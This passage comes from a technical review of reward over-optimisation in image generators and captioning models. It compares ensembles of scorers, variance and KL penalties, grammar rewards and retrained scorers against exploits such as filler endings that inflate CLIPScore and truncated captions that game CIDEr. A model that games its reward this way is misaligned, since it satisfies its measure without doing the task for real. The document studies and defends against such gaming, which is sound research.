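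The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. With λ = 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling, the output that exploits one scorer gets 0.703 and still ranks above the ordinary output. If every score were ten times as large, the same λ would rank it below the ordinary output, at 5.8 against 7.0. A coefficient from a language-model paper therefore can't simply be reused for CLIPScore.

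No rule stops the exploit that all three scorers share. They agree about it, so a penalty for disagreement is zero.

An ensemble's protection depends heavily on how often the same output fools all its scorers. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs fools any given scorer, and that an exploit raises the reward by 0.20. With one scorer, the KL coefficient needed to keep exploits rare is about 0.022, as calculated earlier. If three scorers' errors are independent, only one output in a trillion fools all three, and the coefficient needed falls to about 0.007 when the reward is the lowest of the three scores. But if a tenth of the outputs that fool one scorer fool all three, it falls only to about 0.017.

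### Where the premise was tested first

The most systematic tests were done on language models. Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, which uses a gold reward model and smaller proxies. In one version, they randomly flipped 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The five proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial output layer and the order of the training examples.

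In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty. With the noisy data, it did fall when the ensemble used the mean. In reinforcement learning over 3,000 steps, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it for the length of the run, with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its final score was much lower.

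Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five proxies disagreed during training. With noisy data, the variance of the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. A model trained on the mean evidently moves towards answers that some proxies overrate.

Part of the proxies' error came from random label flips. Copies with different seeds may fit these flips differently, which could explain why combining them helps. An ensemble can work even when its members share a network. In a similar test in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear output layers on one shared network reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. Later work reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) found that ensembles with separate low-rank adapters (small trainable additions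 to a network) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the output layer.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested more directly whether ensemble members share errors, this time with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on validation data. On the summarisation task, for example, the smallest models averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

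The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of several answers. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the chosen answer, while those from other runs gave it clearly lower scores. Larger models had the same gap. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than individual models, but neither type of ensemble eliminated exploitation. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual consistency and too long when it was quality, and assistants overused a formulaic answer format. All members made the same errors, probably because they had learned from the same preference data. Taking the minimum of the members' scores also worked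 worse than the other rules for combining them, although it had done well for Coste and colleagues.

### How different image scorers really are

Many image scorers, including HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic Score, build on CLIP. They differ more than copies of one scorer trained with different seeds, because they learned from different human ratings, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that their shared base is a weakness in an ensemble.

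Hong and colleagues mention a training method, AR-GRPO, whose rewards include HPSv2.1, CLIP, the image-quality model MANIQA and the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL. Two of these four models are closely related, because HPSv2.1 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that CLIP-based scorers, PickScore and HPS can all favour oversaturated colours. Averaging their scores would keep that bias. In Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run, PickScore, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward all rose as the images became oversaturated, so their mean would have risen too. ImageReward rose even though it uses a different encoder, so changing the encoder may not help much if the scorers learned to predict similar preferences.

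Still, scorers related to CLIP do not always fail together. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with CLIP as the only reward and tracked three other scorers. ICT measures agreement with the prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preferences.

| Scorer | Score before training | Change at step 200 | At step 300 | At step 400 |
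|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, the reward | 0.29 | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.77 | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.26 | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.78 | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP model, yet its score fell while CLIP's rose, so fine-tuning had made it somewhat independent of CLIP. A plain sum of the two scores would still have risen, because by step 400 CLIP had gained about 0.021 and HPS had lost only about 0.007. Their minimum would have fallen, because HPS was the lower score throughout. These figures show only how each rule would have scored this run, since a generator trained on either combination would have changed in different ways.

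### A preference scorer combined with an object detector

Hong and colleagues combined a more varied pair, HPS and the object detector Grounding DINO. They trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS alone, the detector alone, the two combined, and ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt.

Training on a single reward mostly improved that reward and closely related metrics. Using the detector or ORM as the reward lowered preference scores, aesthetic scores and DeQA's grades. Using HPS did roughly the opposite, improving aesthetics but reducing agreement with the prompt. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

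Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. The table lists GPT-4o's ratings for the 7-billion-parameter generator; "consistency" means agreement with the prompt.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

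Combining HPS and the detector gave better results on all three ratings than using either alone. Realism fell below its starting level with either one alone, but ended slightly above it with both. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the pair did better than either alone on consistency and realism, but HPS alone had a slightly higher rating for aesthetics. On a second benchmark, which used fine-tuned language models as judges, the smaller model's images scored 0.448 for perceived quality with the pair, 0.424 with HPS alone and 0.423 with the detector alone.

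The pair also seems to have avoided the collapse that occurred in the HPS run soon after step 1,200, since Hong and colleagues report no collapse in the other runs. If the pair's metrics held for all 3,000 steps, the detector delayed any collapse by at least 1,800 steps, but the experiment cannot show whether one would have occurred later.

Although the curves were steadier, training still favoured gains in HPS, and the images still looked unrealistic and oversaturated, with the same kinds of distorted shapes as in the other runs. The curves did not capture some of this damage, so someone who saw only them could easily conclude that the second scorer had solved the problem.

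Adding more rewards did not clearly help. Hong and colleagues also evaluated T2I-R1, an existing training method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question answering model. Based on GPT-4o's ratings, its weighted total for the larger generator was 0.516, the same as the pair's. For the smaller generator, T2I-R1 scored 0.392 and the pair scored 0.379. T2I-R1 also changes how the generator plans its images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rewards.

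### Why the scorers missed distorted shapes

The table ranks the scorers by how accurately they detect artifacts in the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images mentioned earlier. A tie counts as half correct, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
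| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

The detector was right in 78% of the pairs where its scores differed, but it gave equal scores in 143 of the 202 pairs. In the tied pairs, HPS alone would determine the ranking if the two scores were summed. If HPS is as accurate in those pairs as in the whole test, and the detector outweighs it in the others, the sum would be right in about 61% of all pairs, which is worse than ImageReward alone.

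Combining scorers this weak would help little even if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three independent scorers, each right in 53% of pairs, would be right in only about 54%. If each were right in 68%, the vote would be right in about 76%. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA both preferred the flawed image more often than chance would easily explain, so adding either to an ensemble could increase the number of artifacts.

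One published example, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", shows a shared failure.

| Image | HPS | Grounding DINO | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.227 | 0.9 | 0.603 |
| Flawed | 0.290 | 0.9 | 1.000 |

The flawed image gets the highest combined score under the mean, median, minimum and mean minus standard deviation. The three scorers use very different models (a fine-tuned CLIP model, an object detector and a multimodal language model), but none was built to check whether objects have plausible shapes. Hong and colleagues responded by adding ArtifactReward, which does check this.

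The result also suggests a distinction between ensembles whose members estimate the same thing and those whose members measure different things. Coste and colleagues' proxies were the first kind, so disagreement was a sign of error. HPS and an object detector are the second kind, and they can disagree about an ugly picture that contains every requested object. A penalty for disagreement would then lower the picture's reward for reasons that have little to do with exploitation.

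### When one scorer dominates the sum

When scorers use different scales, it is hard to tell how much each one counts. In the four example pairs published by Hong and colleagues, HPS ranges from 0.23 to 0.34 and the detector from 0.4 to 1.0. The detector's scores are higher and vary more, but group normalisation makes it harder to say whether they would dominate a sum.

Suppose four images for one prompt get HPS scores of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. If the detector gives all four a score of 1.0, only HPS makes the summed rewards differ, and GRPO turns these small differences into advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If the detector gives the third image 0.5, the advantages become about 0.5, 0.6, −1.7 and 0.7, and HPS has little effect. The dominant scorer can therefore change from prompt to prompt. This might explain why Hong and colleagues' pair remained biased towards HPS, since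 the detector often gives every image the same score once the generator reliably draws the requested objects. This explanation assumes that training normalised the summed reward.

In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues describe an alternative called Multi-GRPO, which normalises each score separately within the group and then combines the advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k w_k\,\hat{A}_i^{(k)}.$$

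With weights of one half, a tied detector contributes nothing, but HPS produces an update only half as large as before. Separate normalisation can even change an exploit's advantage from positive to negative. Suppose a group contains seven ordinary outputs and one exploit of a single scorer from the first table. If GRPO normalises the mean of the three scores, the exploit gets an advantage of about +2.6. If it normalises each score first, the exploit gets +2.6 from the scorer it exploits and −2.6 from each of the others, which averages to about −0.9. Real groups are noisier, and this works only because two scorers rate the exploit below the ordinary outputs. An exploit that the other scorers rate the same as ordinary outputs would still get a positive advantage.

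The minimum has its own problem with scale. In all of Hong and colleagues' example pairs, HPS is lower than the detector's score, so the minimum would equal HPS and the detector would have no influence at all. Eisenstein and colleagues found a subtler version in reward models trained on choices between two answers to the same prompt. Such training determines only the difference between the two rewards. For any prompt x and answer y, the rewards

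$$r(x,y) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x,y) + C(x)$$

fit the choices equally well, whatever the constant C(x). If each member has a different constant, the minimum mostly reveals which constant is lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two rewards towards zero. Image preference scorers that learn from two images for the same prompt have the same freedom. Under the mean, GRPO removes these constants when it subtracts the group average, but under the minimum it does not, unless one normalises each scorer first.

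Ba and colleagues object to weighted sums for another reason. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so a single target for all of them can push a generator to exploit the scorer on prompts where no real improvement is left. Their method generates candidate images for each prompt before training and keeps those that no other candidate dominates. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The kept images form the Pareto frontier, and training moves the generator's scores towards it.

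Dominance alone would not exclude the output in the first table that exploits one scorer, because no ordinary output matches its score of 0.95. The protection probably comes largely from using candidates that the generator produced before training, when such exploits were rare. In this respect the method resembles a KL penalty. A version that updates the frontier during training loses some of that protection, so Ba and colleagues use it only with the scorers that best predict human choices. For weaker scorers, they have a vision-language model check for early signs of collapse, remove the scorer responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.

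Ba and colleagues also count how many images improve on every scorer at once. This count is a useful addition to mean scores because an average can rise while most images get worse on at least one measure. Their method beat the baseline on two scorers together for 48% of images, and on four for 17%. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the figures would be 25% and about 6%. Human raters preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons, which is stronger evidence than the joint scores because the method directly optimises scorers of this kind.

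### Encoders from outside the CLIP family

DINOv2 learned from images without text, so it should not share CLIP's errors about matching images and words. Mao and colleagues used DINOv2 as a reward by adding a small classifier that learned to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The classifier kept learning as the generator trained, so the generator could not keep exploiting the same weaknesses. Human raters preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images over the original generator's in 72.4% of comparisons.

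They also combined a text reader with CLIP's image encoder, which compared each generated picture with a reference picture:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{text}} + (1-\lambda)\cos(v_{\text{generated}},\,v_{\text{reference}}).$$

The text reader checks spelling and ignores appearance, while the image comparison penalises pictures that look unlike the reference. Raters preferred the aesthetics of this version to those of Flow-GRPO trained for text in 85.3% of comparisons. But the reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the gains may come partly from imitating its pictures. The experiment does not show how much a second encoder would help without those reference images.

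For captions, the obvious encoders to combine are other models that match images and text, but a different encoder can be much worse. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) used CLIPScore's formula with CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. All three had image encoders of the same design, but SigLIP and SigLIP2 differ from CLIP in training data and method. The first two columns of the table give rank correlations with human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. In the last two, guessing would give 50%.

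| Encoder, without fine-tuning | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | Choosing the caption people prefer (%) | Spotting a wrong word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.6 | 51.3 | 81.7 | 90.9 |
| SigLIP | 0.49 | 26.1 | 62.2 | 52.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.6 | 19.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 |

Sarto and colleagues conclude that SigLIP-like models are less suited to judging captions without further training, but a correlation near zero is still surprising for a model trained to match images and text. Preprocessing could be part of the reason, as could CLIPScore's rule of setting negative cosines to zero, which gives every caption with a negative cosine the same score.

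Whatever the cause, adding such a scorer to CLIP would make the reward agree less with human ratings. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations and assume that the two scores are unrelated and have the same spread, their average would have a correlation of only about 37 with the ratings on Flickr8k-Expert. Taking the minimum of the two scores could be even worse, because an almost random score would often determine the reward.

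Fine-tuning helps a great deal. After Sarto and colleagues trained the last layers of SigLIP on COCO captions and additional generated images and captions, its correlation on Flickr8k-Expert rose to 58.8. Training the last layers of SigLIP2 in the same way left it at 4.5, but training every layer raised it to 60.1. But fine-tuning every member of an ensemble on the same captions may give them the same errors, as shared fine-tuning data probably did for Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

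Adding a second encoder, even an accurate one, may not stop a captioner trained on CLIPScore from producing broken endings. Training an encoder to tell matching captions from mismatched ones does little to make it penalise scrambled text, whether the encoder is CLIP or another model. The ending "motion stance" may be specific to one CLIP model, but a captioner trained on two such encoders could learn another ending that neither penalises.

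One way to test whether a candidate encoder would penalise filler is to take the degenerate captions from a training run without defences, remove the filler from each, and count how often the encoder scores the cleaned caption higher. This is more direct than measuring the encoder's correlation with ratings of ordinary captions, because a scorer that ranks good captions poorly might still reject gibberish. An encoder that rarely scores the cleaned caption higher cannot block the filler under any of the combination rules, however different its training was from CLIP's.

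## Fluency and grammar rewards for captioning models

If none of the encoders in a reward penalises meaningless endings, a fluency reward can credit a captioner for writing grammatical sentences without repetition, whatever the image shows. Researchers have added a grammar score to CLIPScore, mixed CLIPScore with a comparison against human captions, and retrained the scorer on broken captions. Honda and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and repaired the captioner after training.

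### A separate grammar score

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, the model trained with CLIPScore as its only reward produced captions with endings such as "motion stance ear stance". To prevent such endings, the UNC and Adobe team trained a small two-layer network called the grammar head. It takes the vector that CLIP's text encoder computes for a caption c and outputs g(c), the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical.

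The head learns from human captions, labelled 1, and corrupted copies of them, labelled 0. The code picks one of five corruptions at random for each copy:

- **Repeat:** copy a run of one to three words and insert it at one to three random places.
- **Remove:** delete a run of one to three words.
- **Insert:** add one to three random words from the vocabulary.
- **Swap:** replace up to three words with random ones.
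- **Shuffle:** put all the words in random order.

With y for the label, the head's loss is the usual binary cross-entropy,

$$-y\log g(c)-(1-y)\log\big(1-g(c)\big).$$

The team trained the head and the text encoder together on the sum of this loss and CLIP's original contrastive loss, and left the image encoder unchanged. The captioner's reward was then

$$R(I,c) = 2\,\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) + g(c),$$

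where I is the image. The table compares this reward with the team's other runs. "Detailed CIDEr" is the CIDEr score against the detailed human captions in FineCapEval.

| Reward after imitation training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Retrieval at rank 1 (%) | Background word recall (%) | Detailed CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
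| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 13.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 | 21.8 | 19.3 |

Adding the grammar score raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. It also removed about two thirds of the captioner's gain in CLIPScore, but only a third of its gain in retrieval and none of its gain in background words. Much of the lost CLIPScore therefore probably came from filler rather than detail. The rise in detailed CIDEr supports this, because that metric compares words with human text and doesn't use CLIP.

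A rough calculation shows why the filler no longer raised the total reward. Going from the grammar-trained captions to the CLIPScore-only ones would raise CLIPScore by 0.067, adding 2 × 0.067 = 0.134 to the reward. The total would still fall if g dropped by more than 0.134. If the head gave clean captions 0.95 and broken ones 0.05 (invented values), the captioner would lose 0.90, almost seven times what it gained. Since g can fall by at most 1, a weight on CLIPScore above about 15 would give the broken captions a higher total reward whatever the head's output.

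The figure of 0.134 is an estimate, because the table's CLIPScores come from the standard CLIP ViT-B/32, while the reward used a retrained text encoder. It also compares finished captioners, whereas training often compares two captions that differ by a few words. If a stray "area" raises CLIPScore by 0.01, it adds 0.02 to the reward, which outweighs a drop in g from 0.999 to 0.985. Such a grammar score should therefore prevent serious errors more reliably than minor ones.

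The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the grammar score g. Retraining the text encoder may have changed the CLIPScore part of the reward too, and the team did not report a run with the retrained encoder but without g.

### Mixing in a metric based on human captions

CIDEr can also serve as a fluency reward, because a caption full of filler shares few word sequences with human captions. When the team trained with both CIDEr and CLIPScore, the captions stayed fluent and scored 124.6 on CIDEr. But they were hardly more detailed than those of the captioner trained on CIDEr alone. Retrieval rose by only 3.5 points, and background word recall did not rise.

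In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested several weights for combining L-CLIPScore with CIDEr in the reward. L-CLIPScore uses CLIPScore's formula with a compressed copy of CLIP that has about a third of the parameters. They trained a captioner for 15 epochs on human captions, then 25 epochs on the weighted sum. The table lists L-CLIPScore multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

| Weight of L-CLIPScore | Weight of CIDEr | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | L-CLIPScore |
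|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 114.5 | 33.9 | 76.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 116.2 | 34.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 115.3 | 34.4 | 77.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 116.7 | 34.6 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 47.2 | 18.3 | 82.3 |

The paper's formula assigns the two weights the other way round, but the first and last rows match the separate CIDEr and L-CLIPScore runs only if the weights are assigned as above.

Even a CIDEr weight of 0.3 prevented the collapse, because CIDEr varies far more between good and broken captions than L-CLIPScore does. If both scores enter the reward at one hundredth of their tabulated values, then at an L-CLIPScore weight of 0.7, switching to the broken captions of the last row would gain 0.7 × 0.043 = 0.030 from L-CLIPScore and lose 0.3 × 0.695 = 0.209 from CIDEr. The gain and loss would balance only at an L-CLIPScore weight of about 0.94. The mixtures in the table are therefore mostly CIDEr rewards,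 which explains why their results are so similar. L-CLIPScore weights between 0.7 and 0.94 might allow more detail without a collapse, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

The paper recommends the 0.7 setting, though the differences between the mixtures are small. The rise in L-CLIPScore is also weak evidence of better descriptions, because the reward includes that score. One example the paper gives of added detail is a caption that mentions a glass of wine, which is in none of the human captions for that picture. Human captions alone can't show whether such an object is in the picture or the model invented it.

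### Retraining the scorer on broken captions

Adding a grammar score or CIDEr to the reward outweighs CLIPScore's bias towards filler but does not remove it. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-Cap, a three-step method intended to remove the bias.

1. Train captioners on CLIPScore and on PAC-S, a related scorer, until they produce broken captions.
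2. Retrain CLIP to give these captions a low similarity to their images.
3. Freeze the retrained scorer and use it as the reward for a captioner that has so far only learned from human captions.

In the second step, each image i in a batch has a human caption $t_i$ and two broken captions, $z_i^1$ and $z_i^2$. The image-to-text part of the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j\left(e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}+e^{\cos(v_i,z_j^1)/\tau}+e^{\cos(v_i,z_j^2)/\tau}\right)}.$$

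With a batch of 256 images, CLIP has to match each image to its human caption among 768 texts. Two of the wrong texts describe the same image in broken language, so recognising the objects is no longer enough to identify the human caption. The text-to-image part of the loss uses only the human captions, because no image is the right match for a broken caption.

This removes one of the causes of exploitation discussed earlier, which is that CLIP's original training batches contained almost no scrambled versions of the right caption. But the retrained scorer can learn to use any consistent difference between human and broken captions, including length. Captions from CLIP-trained captioners tend to be longer, so the scorer may also learn to penalise long, detailed sentences that are grammatical.

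With CLIP ViT-B/32 image features, training on CLIPScore gave a CIDEr of 1.1 and an average of 11.17 repeated words per caption, while Self-Cap gave a CIDEr of 81.4 and 2.63 repeated words. Some repetition is normal because words such as "a" recur, and the captioner averaged 1.47 repeated words per caption before reinforcement learning. Self-Cap therefore removed about 88% of the repetition above that baseline.

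Self-Cap's CIDEr was 72.0, rather than 81.4, when it used image features from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, as the UNC and Adobe team did. This makes its advantage over the grammar-trained captioner, which scored 71.0, much smaller. Self-Cap scored higher on every metric based on human captions, but it repeated words slightly more often.

Moratelli and colleagues also varied the broken captions used to retrain the scorer.

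| Source of the broken captions | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption of human captions | 41.2 | 27.4 | 0.812 |
| Captioner trained on CLIPScore | 57.3 | 27.5 | 0.808 |
| Captioner trained on PAC-S | 78.9 | 27.4 | 0.803 |
| Both captioners | 81.4 | 27.3 | 0.800 |
| Both captioners and artificial corruption | 60.4 | 27.3 | 0.802 |

The artificial corruptions repeated, removed, swapped or replaced words, much as the grammar head's did. They worked far less well than real failures by this measure, and adding them to the real failures lowered CIDEr by 21 points. This may mean that a scorer has to be trained on the faults that captioners produce when they exploit it.

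But METEOR barely differs between the rows. CIDEr is sensitive to caption length, so part of the 40-point gap could come from longer captions instead of worse grammar. The comparison doesn't include repetition counts, which would help separate these two causes.

The improvement carried over to other images. On nocaps, a dataset that includes objects absent from the COCO training data, CIDEr was 46.3 with Self-Cap and 9.8 with CLIPScore. On photographs taken by visually impaired people, the figures were 27.0 and 1.3. Self-Cap also raised retrieval at rank 1 from 24.8% to 47.1% on COCO, but the retrieval model was CLIP ViT-B/32, the same model used to build the reward.

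### Retraining on clean captions alone

Sarto and colleagues' scorer, PAC-S++, shows how much retraining can achieve without training on broken captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO images and human captions, plus an artificial image for each caption and an artificial caption for each image. They then trained captioners for one epoch on several rewards. Each cell in the table gives the result with image features from CLIP ViT-B/32, then from the larger ViT-L/14. A dangling ending is a final word that cannot properly end a caption, such as a preposition, a conjunction or "a".

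| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Dangling endings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112.4 / 119.4 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| CIDEr | 129.6 / 143.3 | 1.32 / 1.43 | 24.7 / 32.3 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 / 1.4 | 12.23 / 11.23 | 99.2 / 34.8 |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 / 51.8 | 5.13 / 4.16 | 0.7 / 1.3 |
| CLIPScore with human captions | 92.5 / 101.9 | 2.57 / 2.16 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| PAC-S++ with human captions | 109.1 / 118.9 | 1.79 / 1.47 | 0.3 / 0.9 |

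PAC-S++ more than halved repeated words and nearly eliminated dangling endings, but its captions still contained about three times as many repeated words as the untrained baseline's. Self-Cap's lower count of 2.63 suggests that including broken captions in the retraining helps. The comparison is reasonably fair because both studies used the same kind of small captioner, with identical CIDEr scores before reinforcement learning.

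The last two rows use a different kind of mixture. If a is the caption's score against the image and b is its highest cosine similarity to any human caption of that image, the reward is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both values are fairly high. Using it raised CIDEr from 1.1 to 92.5 without modifying CLIP. The captioner also kept about half of the CLIPScore gain from the CLIPScore-only run, scoring 0.799, compared with 0.755 before reinforcement learning and 0.844 with CLIPScore alone.

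The result is surprising because CLIP's text encoder also computes b, and CLIP is not very sensitive to word order. A plausible explanation is that filler moves a caption's vector away from those of clean human captions without reducing its similarity to the image. Li and colleagues saw a smaller effect with L-CLIPScore, where adding this comparison raised CIDEr from 47.2 to 79.1. Like a mixture with CIDEr, the method needs human captions for every training image, whereas the grammar head and Self-Cap need them only while the scorer is being built.

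### Captions that stop too early

The CIDEr row shows that a metric added to protect fluency can also be exploited. Captioners trained on CIDEr had the highest CIDEr scores and the fewest repeated words in the table, but 24.7% to 32.3% of their captions had dangling endings, compared with 0.3% before reinforcement learning. Sarto and colleagues quote one caption that describes people "sitting on a bench on a" and another that mentions a sign "on the side of a".

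CIDEr's formula suggests why the captions stop mid-phrase. A fragment such as "on the side of a" matches word sequences in many human captions, but the noun that should follow may match none. By stopping before the noun, the captioner still scores for the fragment and doesn't risk adding a word that fails to match. A repetition count doesn't detect this fault, so a researcher who checked only CIDEr and repetition would have concluded that these captions were the best.

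Captioning researchers had already addressed the flaw in 2018 with a language prior, which steers the captioner towards normal word sequences.

CIDEr training does not always produce dangling endings, however. Raters in Honda and colleagues' study gave a CIDEr-trained captioner 4.83 out of 5 for fluency, which would be hard to reach if a quarter of its captions broke off. The difference may come from details of the training code, such as whether the reward treats the end of the sentence as a word that has to match. Neither Li and colleagues nor the UNC and Adobe team counted dangling endings, so their results don't show whether training on mixtures of CIDEr and CLIP-based scores also produces them.

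The grammar head's training data contains few captions with dangling endings. The code chooses word removal for one corrupted copy in five, and for a ten-word caption, removal deletes the final word about 11% of the time. So only about 2% of the corrupted copies would lose their final word, and some of those would still be complete sentences. The head might recognise dangling endings anyway, but this would need a separate test.

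### What readers compared

The UNC and Adobe team tested the grammar reward with human raters. They generated captions for 50 images and asked ten people per question which of two captions described the image better. One caption came from the grammar-trained captioner and the other from a captioner trained to imitate human captions, with or without training on CIDEr as well. The table gives the percentage of judgments for and against the grammar-trained captioner; the rest were ties.

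| Criterion | Against imitation only: for / against | Against CIDEr: for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0 / 41.8 | 51.0 / 30.8 |
| Background | 52.8 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 25.4 |
| Objects | 52.0 / 36.6 | 55.2 / 32.8 |
| Attributes | 57.2 / 36.8 | 55.8 / 37.2 |
| Relations | 44.6 / 44.2 | 49.2 / 39.6 |

The team concludes that raters strongly preferred its captions on all criteria. This conclusion is fair for the overall comparison with CIDEr, but the overall lead over imitation alone is less certain. Even if all 500 or so judgments were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Judgments of the same image are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. For relations between objects, the result was nearly a tie.

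The study supports the claim that the grammar-trained captions are more useful than ordinary ones. It doesn't show how much the grammar score helped, because raters never saw captions from the CLIPScore-only run. Raters also didn't score fluency, so a slightly awkward caption could still win overall by mentioning more of the background. Moratelli and colleagues evaluated Self-Cap only with automatic metrics, not human raters.

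### False statements in fluent captions

The grammar score g(c) depends only on the caption. If a captioner changes only "broccoli" to "pasta", the sentence remains grammatical and g should hardly change. Only the CLIPScore part of the reward can protect against invented objects, and it is as weak at detecting them as it was without the grammar score.

The published examples are mixed. For the image of a dog beside a plate, the grammar-trained captioner wrote "a plate of food" instead of wrongly mentioning pasta, which is correct but vague. For an image of a single elephant, it correctly mentioned one elephant instead of several.

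Other captions contain errors that look like ordinary English, not like shuffled or randomly inserted words. A lone zebra is "standing together" in the snow, a man riding a bicycle is "walking on a bike", and aeroplanes are parked "on a wet airport terminal". These errors could be ordinary mistakes of a small captioner, or phrases that raise CLIPScore without lowering g much. Comparing them with the captioner's output for the same images before reinforcement learning would help to distinguish these explanations.

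Retraining the scorer might improve accuracy more. On the wrong-noun test described earlier, PAC-S++ ranked the correct caption higher in 90.2% of cases, compared with 87.2% for CLIPScore. This is a modest improvement in detecting errors inserted for the test. A captioner trained on PAC-S++ can still learn to make false statements that the scorer wrongly rewards.

In the grammar-head experiment, the fluency reward improved the captions rather than just hiding the damage. They became more readable, and they agreed more closely with detailed human captions than they had before reinforcement learning. The evidence about their accuracy is much weaker. A better test would count false statements in captions from runs with and without the fluency reward, and compare captions of similar length, because longer captions can contain more errors.

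The experiments also provide little evidence about longer training. The UNC and Adobe team trained for 25 epochs with the grammar reward but published only the final scores. Sarto and colleagues trained for a single epoch with PAC-S++. A frozen scorer has a fixed set of errors, and a captioner that trains long enough may learn to exploit those that remain. One could collect the new failures and retrain the scorer again, but Self-Cap's published experiments use only one such round.

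### Repairing a captioner after training

Honda and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a finished captioner. This layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They trained it for one epoch on human captions, which took about ten minutes on a single GPU.

Honda and colleagues addressed a different problem, the tendency of captioners trained on CIDEr to write generic sentences. They traced it to the way reinforcement learning samples captions. A captioner rarely samples rare words, so it rarely gets a reward for them. Each update makes common words more probable and rare ones even less likely to be sampled.

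Simple fine-tuning on human captions partly reverses this. Their weighted version puts more emphasis on rare words by multiplying two probabilities during training:

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{new}}(w)\,p_{\text{old}}(w).$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the captioner and $p_{\text{new}}$ from the output layer being retrained. Suppose the frozen copy gives "docked" a probability of 1% and "floating" 99%, while the human caption says "docked". The new layer would have to give "docked" 99% to bring the combined probability to one half. Training therefore adjusts the new layer strongly for words with a low $p_{\text{old}}$ and very little for words with a high one.

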